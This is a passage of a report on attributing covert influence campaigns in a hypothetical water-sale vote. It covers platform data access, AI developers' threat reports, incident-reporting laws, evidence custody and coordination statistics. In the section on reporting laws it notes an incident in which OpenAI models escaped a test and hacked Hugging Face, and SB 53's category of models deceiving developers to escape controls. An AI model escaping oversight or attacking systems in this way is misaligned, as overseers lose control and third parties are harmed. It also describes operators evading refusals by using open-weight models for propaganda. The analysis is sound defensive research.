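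For the posts that remained, TikTok's interface offered 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a browser, and Instagram's offered 100 of 236. The missing fields included moderation labels, signs that the platform had reduced a post's visibility, and labels for AI-generated content. Democracy Reporting International checked the documentation of several large platforms in late 2025 and found that only YouTube supplied AI labels to researchers. But the platforms do have these labels. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. The labels would be an obvious place to start an investigation, though they wouldn't prove who made a video.

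The conditions of use are also a problem. TikTok gives academics an API but restricts NGOs to a closed environment, where it reviews every script and releases only aggregated results. Meta's interface limits exports to aggregates too. An NGO node could therefore find a cluster of accounts but be unable to export the list it needs to support a finding. In late 2025 TikTok also demanded to see research seven days before publication, and X could order researchers to delete data within 24 hours of a written request. A body that has to defend its findings in court can't keep its only copy of the evidence under X's rule.

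### Scraping, donations, test accounts and purchased data

Researchers have several ways around the official interfaces, and all of them have gaps.

Scraping, which means using software to copy public web pages, is the most useful fallback for public posts because investigators can start within hours and keep their own copies. The X decision also strengthens their legal position, and the Commission thinks they do not need to ask permission first. But Duncan Allen of Democracy Reporting International told WIRED that scraping can't capture an account's complete follower list, which makes networks hard to map. LinkedIn's terms still banned all scraping in late 2025, data protection law applies to public posts too, and platforms have sued researchers.

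In data donation, volunteers hand over the data a platform holds about them or the content it has shown them. If 300 residents donated their feeds, investigators could see how often the pro-sale accounts reached real people. However, the volunteers would not be typical residents, and whoever runs the accounts would not donate their own data.

Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts, which show exactly what a platform delivers, including labels that its research interface omits. However, a few dozen accounts can't represent a city, and platforms generally prohibit fake accounts. Using them is also embarrassing for an institution that exists to expose fake accounts. An attribution body could use its test accounts only for reading and disclose in its report how many it ran and what they did.

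Many researchers buy data. Of the 54 respondents to CEDMO's survey *Access to Data for Researchers* (2024), 40 were using some research tool, and the commercial monitoring service Gerulata Juno was among the most common. Such services can cover several platforms at once, but they rarely explain fully how they collect their data, and another team can't repeat the analysis without buying the same product. The body would also need to check whether the seller works for anyone involved in the case.

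| Method | Coverage | Legal risk | Can others repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Public posts; follower lists incomplete | Moderate; lower for eligible researchers in the EU | Yes, from saved copies, but posts may disappear |
| Donated data | What volunteers saw and did | Low with consent; higher where files contain other people's data | Partly; privacy limits sharing |
| Test accounts | Everything sent to a few artificial users | Moderate to high, because they usually break platform terms | The method yes, the exact feeds no |
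| Purchased data | Broad, but the seller decides | Depends on how the seller obtained it | Only with the same product |

Klinger and colleagues recommend scraping and data donations mainly as a check on data from the platforms. In an urgent case, it makes more sense to start with scraped posts and then use the platforms' data to find out what the scraping missed.

### Outside the EU

Researchers anywhere can apply under Article 40, but they have to study risks in the EU. An American university could investigate a campaign aimed at Hungarian voters, and the X decision would let it collect posts about other countries for comparison. It could not use the DSA to investigate a vote in Ohio. Services below the EU's size threshold don't have to provide access, although some are more open than the largest platforms. Telegram and Bluesky, for example, let anyone with an account use their APIs.

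Elsewhere, access largely depends on what companies choose to offer, and they have been offering less. Boutopoulou (2026) recalls in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, a year later. She was lead author on a British taskforce's report on the problem, published on 9 September 2026. According to Gardener's (2026) summary in *Final report*, the taskforce recommends clearer legal guidance on scraping, common standards for data donation, and an independent data intermediary created by statute. The intermediary could help accredit researchers, manage secure access and deal with platforms on researchers' behalf.

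That last proposal could suit an attribution network better than Article 40(4) does, if the accreditation rules admitted NGOs. Researchers could also deal with one organisation instead of negotiating with each platform. But these are recommendations, and Parliament would have to legislate for the intermediary. If the city with the water vote were British, investigators today would have only the platforms' voluntary tools, scraped posts, and any data residents chose to donate.

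## Getting evidence from AI developers and incident reports

Platforms hold records of what accounts posted. If a language model wrote the posts, the company that runs the model may have records of how someone produced them, which platforms cannot supply.

### What only a developer can see

A developer can usually see a customer's prompts, the model's responses, the times and internet connections used, and an email address, phone number or payment card. Prompts can reveal plans that never appear in the posts the customer publishes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to write code to automate logins on several social media platforms and to polish their internal work reports.

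A developer can also link posts across platforms. Suppose X, Facebook and a local forum each host a few hundred of the suspicious accounts in the water vote. None of the three can see the others' logs, but a developer could search its own outputs and find that it had generated 900 of the posts. It should then count how many customers requested them. If two customers produced all 900, that points to an organised campaign, whereas 850 customers would suggest residents who had help with their writing.

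A customer account doesn't always correspond to one person, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. People also share accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that pools accounts held with several AI developers and can mask individual users' traffic. Under some business contracts, the developer also doesn't keep the customer's prompts.

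Each developer sees only part of an operation. Anthropic loses sight of an operation once it goes live, and relies on open-source research and data from other companies to find out what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. An attribution body would therefore have to ask several developers the same question.

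### Three threat reports from 2026

Developers choose which cases to publish in their threat reports, and Anthropic warns that its examples aren't typical misuse, so nobody can use the reports to estimate how common such cases are.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) named the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute on five platforms, and judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic signs that they were Russian. Readers cannot check these findings for themselves.

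They can check the institute's website for themselves. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles there and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including one on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science. The copying is good evidence of deception, but it doesn't show that anyone involved was in Russia. OpenAI named no individual operators and said it couldn't determine how the users in Russia were connected to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

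In its September report, Anthropic traced an operation running about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Anthropic had banned an account used to write and rewrite stories for the sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake X accounts posted comments to amplify them. Anthropic published a sample of the sites and an identifier from their shared hosting, and offers the full list separately.

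With that material, outsiders can check Anthropic's claims that the sites shared infrastructure and were registered within a ten-week window. They can also look for the nearly identical articles about the Congo-Rwanda conflict that the sites published within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the account to the agency, an accusation that could ruin a business. It couldn't confirm who had commissioned the articles, and it found no evidence that a government directed the work.

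In another of Anthropic's cases, INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, an outside group that investigates Russian operations, tipped off the company about a Russian-run campaign at a radio station in the Central African Republic. The group's reporting also confirmed the identities of the people involved. Attribution bodies and developers could cooperate in this way, but someone other than the source of the tip should confirm who was involved.

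Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed less about influence operations in its May report. It said that actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and other persuasive material, but it didn't name the organisations behind them. It had not seen the content these actors generated with its tools appear in public, so outsiders had nothing to compare. It did name a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload. Google suspects that the campaign's videos use cloned voices because they sound so much like real journalists, and other analysts can make the same comparison.

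Google's report also shows how a developer investigates without logs. Its analysts concluded with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model, probably not Google's Gemini, to develop a piece of attack software. They cited the code's textbook style and an invented severity score. A developer that has to rely on such clues has little advantage over any other skilled analyst.

### Models that leave no central record

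Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them. An operator who runs such a model on a private computer sends nothing to the developer, so the developer has no customer account or prompt log for investigators to request. If the operator instead rents the model from a hosting company, that company may have records, but investigators would first have to identify it.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily 17 models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. It counted a response as compliant if the response repeated the claim or made it more harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.5%, and Ministral 14B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, 90.7%. Another AI model judged the responses and agreed with human judges in 92.3% of the cases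 the humans checked.

An operator can therefore avoid both refusals and record-keeping by using an open-weight model. Threat reports will tend to miss operators who do this. If a developer finds no match for the posts in the water vote, that is some evidence that its own service didn't produce them, but it isn't evidence that people wrote them.

### What developers must report by law

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A covert influence campaign might breach those laws, but the definition doesn't mention such campaigns, so a developer could decide not to report one.

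The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums. If the water vote were a referendum, this category might cover software the operator had built for the campaign. But the duty to report would then fall on the operator, which would be unlikely to report itself.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a narrower definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" involves one of the following:

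- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or after the developer loses control of the model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage
- a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A crowd of fake residents meets none of these criteria. SB 53 also did not cover an incident much closer to its purpose, in which OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have also enacted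 incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also file reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, so an attribution body could send information to California. But it couldn't read developers' reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law.

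### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The EU opened another route to evidence on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to apply for ChatGPT data under Article 40, as they can for TikTok or X. The Commission can fine very large services up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

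It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT those rights cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function are only some of its users there. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. The question matters a great deal for attribution because operators use chat to write posts. Operators who connect their own software to OpenAI's models may not be using ChatGPT.

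The right to public data won't help much, because most conversations are private. Researchers would need to use the procedure for non-public data, which nobody had completed by mid-September, according to Weller's keynote. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but it may only have applied for access.

| Legal duty | Who receives the information | What outside researchers can see |
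|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right of access to the reports |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | No right of access to the reports |
| SB 53: critical safety incidents | California Office of Emergency Services | No reports; the office must produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
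| DSA: data from ChatGPT's designated service | Researchers whose applications succeed | Public data, and non-public data with a regulator's approval |

### Incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are much easier to consult. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Most submissions are links to news articles. Editors decide whether the event meets the database's definition of an incident, group reports about the same event, and list the "alleged" developer, deployer and victims. They check that a published source describes the event, but they don't investigate who was responsible.

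The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies more on automation. Its software collects news articles, groups those that seem to be about the same event and classifies them. It can cover more news than a few editors could read, but it can't establish whether the journalists were right. The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. If countries adopt it, they can compare incidents more easily, but a report with every item filled in can still contain a false accusation.

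Suppose a local newspaper quotes an opponent of the water sale who blames a consultancy, and twelve other outlets repeat the story. An incident database could then list thirteen reports and name the consultancy as the alleged deployer, although the accusation rests on one person's guess. An attribution body should use these databases to find cases and earlier coverage, then trace each accusation to its original evidence.

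### Insiders

An employee might know that a developer closed an account linked to the water campaign and never published the case. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 protects some employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer endangers public health or safety or has broken the law. Whistleblowers who win in court can also recover their legal fees, as the National Law Review notes. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards.

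SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect someone who takes the same information to a university or an NGO. An attribution body should tell sources this before they hand over anything.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may hesitate to give evidence. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they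 feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public statements don't show which side is right, and the dispute wasn't about influence operations. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees at any developer could reasonably conclude that contact with outside investigators might cost them their jobs. An attribution body therefore can't count on insiders to come forward regularly. When one does, the body should check the material against evidence from elsewhere and ask what the source stands to gain.

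### A minimum disclosure agreement

No law gives an attribution body reliable access to AI developers' records, so the body should negotiate a standing agreement with each developer before a case begins. The agreement could work without the developer handing over anyone's conversations.

The body would send the developer one post from each suspicious account, mixed with an equal number from accounts it knows to be genuine, without revealing which are which. It would leave out very short posts, because many people might independently write "Vote yes on Tuesday". The developer would search its stored outputs for close matches. If it matched 880 of the 1,100 suspicious posts (80%) and 11 of the 1,100 genuine ones (1%), the difference would be hard to explain as chance. The number of customers behind the 880 matches would help the body judge whether one operator generated the posts or many residents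 used the same writing aid.

The agreement should contain at least these terms:

| Subject | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Preservation | The developer saves the relevant records within 24 hours of a request and keeps them for a year. |
| First answer, within 5 days | Number of matching posts, number of customers behind them, dates, and whether the customers used a chatbot or their own software. |
| Fuller answer, within 30 days | Countries of connection, any shared payment methods or devices, a summary of the tasks requested, and known gaps in the records. |
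| Privacy | Codes replace customers' names, full prompts stay with the developer, and it gives no details about customers with fewer than ten matches. |
| Identity | The developer names an organisation to the body only after two approved analysts have inspected the evidence on the developer's premises. It gives private individuals' names only to authorities with a legal right to them. |
| Audit | An independent auditor tests the searches every year and publishes the error rates. |

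The privacy threshold protects a resident who asked a chatbot to improve one post. But an operator could stay below it by spreading the work over hundreds of accounts, so the developer should first group accounts that share a payment method or device. Lawyers would have to confirm that the searches comply with data protection law.

The auditor could generate 200 texts through ordinary customer accounts and slip them into real requests. If the developer found only 170, the body would know that the developer's searches miss about 15% of matches and could treat negative answers cautiously. The auditor should also see a list of the influence operations that the developer stopped but did not publish, since a company may prefer to keep an embarrassing case quiet.

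Developers already share technical indicators with industry partners and some researchers, so parts of this agreement would extend what they do now. They might still refuse because of the cost, the legal risk or possible bad publicity. The body can't force them, but it can list in each report which developers searched their records and which declined.

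## Collecting and preserving open-source evidence

Platforms can take months to answer requests for data and AI developers can refuse them, so most investigations will start from public material such as posts, profile pictures, videos and company registers. This material can vanish within hours, and the accused may later say the investigators invented it. The body must be able to show what its analysts saw, when they saw it, and that nobody has changed the record since.

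The main guide to this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote for people who investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) says the protocol reads like a law and doesn't work for journalists. That may be true for a reporter on a deadline, but an attribution body needs records closer to a court's standard because regulators could base sanctions on its findings.

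### The procedure

The steps run in this order, though a new lead can send investigators back to an earlier one:

1. Plan. The team writes down its questions, who will do what, which platforms local people use, who might attack the investigation, and which groups hardly appear online.
2. Search. Analysts record their search terms and the route to each relevant item, and keep known facts apart from assumptions. They also list what would clear the suspects. In the water vote, that could be proof that the accounts belong to residents.
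3. Assess. Before saving an item, they ask whether it is relevant, looks reliable, may soon disappear and is safe to download, and what legal duties come with keeping it. This stops them from hoarding personal data.
4. Collect. The minimum for court is the web address, the page's source code and a screenshot of the full page. Analysts should also save embedded images and videos, metadata (data about the file, such as its upload time), and any comments that help to explain the post.
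5. Preserve. They lock away the original and work only on copies. IT experts recommend three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.
6. Verify. They examine the source, the file and what it shows, and check that the three fit together. They can say they have the first copy they found online, but not the first copy, since people may have shared it privately before.
7. Analyse. They build timelines, maps and networks from the verified items and look for gaps.

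### A log entry for one post

Chain of custody is the dated record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what they did with it. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does its hash. For example, the common SHA-256 method gives the word "hello" a 64-character code that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" one that starts with 185f8db3.

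This invented entry for the water vote adapts the Protocol's collection form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | WV-0412, a post supporting the sale |
| Reason for collecting | Possible link to 37 similar posts; the account may disappear |
| Collector | Analyst 3, node B, using read-only account NB-02 and the node's research connection |
| Time (UTC) | 14 October 2026, 19:06:12 to 19:07:40; clock synchronised with a time server |
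| Target | Full web address, post number and account number |
| Files | Source code, full-page screenshot, profile picture, 14 replies |
| Software | Name and version of the capture tool |
| Hashes | One for each file, plus one for the list of hashes: 7c1e94b0… |
| Custody, 14 October, 19:15 | Analyst 3 moves the originals to locked storage |
| Custody, 15 October, 09:10 | Node D receives a copy, recalculates the hashes and gets the same codes |
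| Custody, 15 October, 10:30 | Analyst 5 makes a working copy to compare the wording |

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone hashed it. It doesn't show that the post was genuine or that the analyst captured it honestly, since an analyst could edit the page before hashing it. Two nodes should therefore capture important posts separately, and each should send its hashes to the other nodes the same day so that it can't swap the files later without being detected.

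### Tracing the launcher that shot down MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Four months later, the open-source investigation group Bellingcat published *Origin of the Separatists' Buk* (2014), which traced a Buk, a Russian-designed tracked missile launcher, mainly through pictures on social media. Bellingcat's *MH17* (2015) sets out the case more fully.

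The investigators first established the launcher's route. Photos and videos showed it on the back of a truck in Donetsk, Zuhres and Torez, then driving under its own power in Snizhne. The investigators matched landmarks in the images to maps, and reporters from three news organisations visited Zuhres and Torez and confirmed the locations there. Shadows in the Torez imagery indicated a time of about 12:30, and residents told other journalists they had seen the launcher just after noon. The truck had a phone number on its side, and the owner said separatists had taken over his yard. A satellite picture from 11:08 that morning showed the yard without the truck's trailer. A video from the next day showed the same truck carrying a launcher with three missiles instead of the usual four.

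Bellingcat then looked for the same launcher elsewhere. Russian civilians had filmed a military convoy in June that included a launcher Bellingcat called "3×2", because the middle digit of its number was unreadable. It matched the launcher in Donetsk in its paint, its loading marks, a burn mark above the exhaust and the damage to the rubber skirt above its tracks. But one kink in the skirt didn't match. Either these were different skirts, or flattening the photo for comparison had hidden a bend. More pictures from Russia showed a tear that bent the skirt outwards at that point. Bellingcat also compared the Donetsk launcher with others from both countries, and none matched nearly as well. Other vehicles in the convoy appeared in photos that soldiers had taken at the base of Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, near Kursk.

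In May 2018 the official Dutch-led Joint Investigation Team also concluded that the missile had come from the 53rd Brigade, RFE/RL reported. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) records findings that separatist fighters brought the launcher from Russia, that it fired the missile from a field near Pervomaiskyi, and that it was soon back in Russia. The court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. It could not establish what the crew did, who ordered the launch or why.

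The official investigators had evidence that Bellingcat could not get, including phone records and protected witnesses. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) shows how they used it to test one photo of the launcher. Someone emailed them the photo in 2017, without metadata and labelled with the wrong city. They published it, and Bellingcat soon placed it outside a hairdresser's on Illicha Avenue in Donetsk. The investigators reached the same result from their own material. Meteorologists calculated from the light that the photo was taken between 08:48 and 09:32. At 09:08 the phone of a man escorting the launcher connected to a mast on that street, and investigators had a recording of him telling someone to stop in the left lane. Three witnesses had also described the launcher in the left lane in 2015, before the photo was public, so they couldn't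 have copied that detail from it.

Other people could repeat most of Bellingcat's steps because it linked to its sources and explained which landmark or mark led to which conclusion. The court also wanted experts' work to be repeatable. Almaz-Antey, the Russian state-owned company that makes the Buk, had calculated a different launch site. The company knew the weapon well, but its calculations did not persuade the court because other experts couldn't reproduce them.

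Bellingcat left most of its research on more than 200 soldiers unpublished and gave it to the official team. An attribution body can similarly have a second node check evidence that is too sensitive to publish. It will rarely get evidence as good as the damaged skirt, though, because fake accounts don't leave physical traces.

### Citizen Lab and its critics

Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, works more like a node in the proposed network. The university's ethics board reviews its research involving people, and participants agree to have their phones examined. The lab also takes part in outside checks of technical work. In 2021 Amnesty International asked it to test a method for finding Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. According to Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods for Identifying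 Pegasus Spyware* (2021), the lab received a description of the method and backups of several phones, analysed the backups without being told their background, and confirmed the infections.

Citizen Lab's wording distinguishes the spyware from the customer who used it. Its *Response to NSO Group on the Great iPwn Report* (2021) notes that the title of a report on the hacking of 36 Al Jazeera journalists referred to a "suspected" NSO exploit. In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that spyware had targeted or infected at least 65 people linked to Catalonia and its independence movement. It did not conclusively name an operator, but said strong circumstantial evidence suggested a link to the Spanish authorities.

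In *The Pegasus spyware scandal*, Olivas Osuna (2023) criticized the Catalan report at length. He argued that nobody had independently validated it, and that Citizen Lab was too sure of its method, denied possible false positives, and left fieldwork to a political activist with no experience. Citizen Lab had already admitted, in a correction in its *CatalanGate Report* (2022), that a problem with how it labelled participants had led it to misidentify one person. It checked the other 64 cases, found no similar errors, and said that the mistake affected neither the number of infections nor its technical method. Syynimaa, an outside researcher, called the criticism part of a disinformation campaign that used pseudoscience.

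Calling it a campaign doesn't answer the objection about fieldwork. An activist who helps choose whose phones to test can distort the picture of who was targeted, even if every infection is real. The objection about validation also has some merit, because Amnesty checked a sample of the Catalan cases after Citizen Lab had checked Amnesty's method. An attribution body should use reviewers who don't rely on it to review their own work. But Citizen Lab's caution on the main question held up well. In May 2022, Spanish media reported that the head of Spain's intelligence service had told a parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 of these people with court approval.

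### What generative AI changes

Some of the accused in the MH17 case suggested that the pictures and recordings were fake. The court found it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence of different types so quickly and consistently. That was a good argument about evidence from 2014, but today one person could generate twenty matching photos of a launcher and comments on them from invented neighbours. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, told a UN meeting in July that people already use synthetic media to fabricate footage from conflict zones.

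An image generator can't add an entry to a phone company's records or put metal fragments in a wreck. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the number of items from sources the suspected operator doesn't control than to the total number of items.

They also have to expect false trails. The operator behind the water campaign could generate invoices that name a rival company as the client and send them to the attribution body as a leak. Governments have done similar things without AI. Four days after the crash, Russia's defence ministry presented satellite pictures that supposedly showed a Ukrainian launcher leaving its base on 17 July. Bellingcat compared them with a commercial satellite picture from that day and found that the ministry's pictures showed vegetation that had been cleared weeks earlier, so their dates were false. Independent archives made before a dispute are just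 as useful against AI forgeries. If only the sender vouches for a convenient document, the body should treat it only as a lead.

Real footage is also easier to dismiss now that convincing fakes are common, because more people will believe claims that it is fake. In 2018 Russian officials said a video of the launcher was fake because lines that should have been parallel in the scene didn't meet at one point in the image. Several experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute tried the test and got significantly different meeting points, so the test couldn't show manipulation. Smaller nodes could get outside help, for example from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. WITNESS's *Reality Check* (2026) describes how the organisation adapted the force for Brazil's October election.

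### What provenance marks prove

C2PA is an industry standard for attaching to a file a signed record of who or what made it and how it was edited. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular digital key signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed content since. It doesn't show that the scene is real, because a camera can sign a photo of a screen. Signing can also fail. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that Nikon's Z6 III camera got C2PA support in August 2025, but a flaw in the signing process led to the withdrawal of all its certificates. The service had not returned by early 2026.

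These records often don't survive reposting, because most large platforms strip them when compressing uploads. Makeinfluence's *Content Credentials C2PA* explains that a platform may use the record to add its own label and then delete it, which leaves investigators with a label they can't check. Armstrong (2025) found that records at the Canadian broadcaster CBC also frequently lost information or failed verification after passing through its image system or going online.

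*C2PA content credentials* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, found C2PA records in only 15 of the 6,845 images it had collected by July, or 0.22%. This suggests that investigators will seldom find such a record, but it doesn't measure how often records survive, since most of those images probably never had one. Platforms also miss marks that are present. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* describes a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

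Google's SynthID instead hides a signal in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels, and Google designed it to survive cropping and compression. Detecting the signal is good evidence that a tool using SynthID made or edited the image. Failing to detect it is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because many generators don't use SynthID and someone may have damaged the signal. Even a correct detection can mislead, because someone could take a real photo of the mayor with the bidder, make a small change with a Google tool, and then point to the signal as proof that the meeting never happened.

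An attribution body should ask for the original file, record any marks it finds, and never treat a missing mark as evidence either way.

### Consent, privacy and harm to staff

OHCHR says that investigators should include personal information in their analyses only if it serves a direct purpose and the people concerned have agreed. Requiring consent works for witnesses and people who donate data, but not for suspected operators, who would delete their accounts if asked for consent. An ethics board should therefore approve exceptions in advance, and analysts should replace ordinary residents' names with codes as soon as they no longer need the names.

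The Protocol also recommends that investigators browse under false identities so the people they are investigating can't trace them. They should never use a real person's photo, and should log what each identity does. As with test accounts, an attribution body should use such identities only to read.

Reading thousands of threats or watching violent videos can traumatise staff even if they never leave the office. OHCHR suggests turning off the sound at first, making the picture smaller, warning colleagues before sharing graphic material, working in pairs and not working late at night. Partners may notice changes in behaviour that the affected person doesn't see or want to admit. Investigators can also be abused online, and women often face sexual threats, so the plan for each case should include money for psychological support.

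## Testing whether accounts are coordinated or run by AI

A well-kept archive shows what each account posted, but not whether one person ran many of them. In the water vote, analysts with 4,000 saved accounts would have to test separately whether the accounts acted together and whether a language model wrote their posts, because a coordinated group can write its own posts and people with no connection to each other may all use AI to write theirs.

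### Finding accounts that act together

A single account rarely gives a campaign away. As Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, point out, one account that changes its username means little, but a group that keeps rotating the same usernames is unlikely to be doing so by coincidence. Their method looks for similarities that independent people would seldom produce:

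1. Choose a trace. Analysts state what would look suspicious and pick a record that would reveal it, such as shared links, images, hashtags or posting times.
2. Remove accounts with too little activity to judge.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Set a threshold and connect the pairs that exceed it.
5. Extract the connected clusters and inspect them by hand.

One common measure for step 3 is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items two accounts have in common by the number of different items that either of them posted:

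J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose account A posted links 1, 2, 3 and 4, account B posted links 2, 3, 4 and 5, and account C posted links 4, 6 and 7. A and B both posted three of their five combined links, so they score 0.6. A and C both posted one of their six, so they score 0.17. But if link 4 is the council's own page about the sale, everyone has a reason to share it. With that link excluded, A and B still score 0.5, while A and C score 0. Pacheco and colleagues recommend giving popular items less weight.

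One study used the Jaccard coefficient to measure the overlap between the images that 2,945 Twitter accounts had posted about the Hong Kong protests. After keeping only the most similar 1% of account pairs, it found 315 accounts in suspicious clusters, some supporting the protests and some opposing them.

### Comparing the similarity with chance

Keeping the top 1% of pairs flags some pairs even when every account acts independently. A fixed cutoff for statistical significance doesn't solve this. The 4,000 accounts form about 8 million pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of independent pairs would flag about 80,000 if no accounts were coordinated.

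In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compare each pair of accounts with an explicit model of chance. For each item that both accounts shared, they measure how soon one followed the other, then randomly redraw the timing 100 times as if the accounts were independent. If exactly one redraw puts the two shares at least as close together as they really were, the p-value is (1 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.02. The researchers then combine the p-values for all the items the pair shared.

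The result depends heavily on what counts as independent behaviour. The loosest of their four models lets an action fall anywhere in the period the data cover, so two people who both post after work can look suspicious. The strictest keeps each item's burst of popularity, which helps avoid flagging people who react to the same news but can also miss a real campaign. The researchers tried the models on 26 known operations, with separate networks for actions such as reposting and using hashtags. Their theory predicted that detection would be easy in 84% of the networks under the loosest model and 36% under the strictest.

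The study also found that a dense cluster is poor evidence by itself. Under a model that preserves each account's daily rhythm, 51 networks were impossible to solve according to the theory. A standard search still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them, but only 15 of those clusters matched the known operation better than a random guess would.

Small groups are much harder to find than large ones. Let n be the number of accounts, k the size of the hidden group, and μ the amount by which an average coordinated pair scores above chance, in standard deviations. According to Iannucci and colleagues, practical methods can detect the group when μ exceeds the smaller of these two values:

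√n / (k − 1)  and  √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The limit is about 0.005 for 1,100 accounts hidden among 4,000 and about 3.3 for 20 accounts, so each pair in the smaller group would need a signal roughly 700 times as strong. The formula assumes that pairs behave independently and that the hidden accounts form one uniform group, which real campaigns will only approximate. But it shows why a body that finds no coordination can't rule out a small operation.

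### Coordinated accounts may be genuine

In another case study, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called "Backfire Trump" that advocated stricter gun control. These accounts were coordinated, but the similarity of their posts alone doesn't show that they used invented identities.

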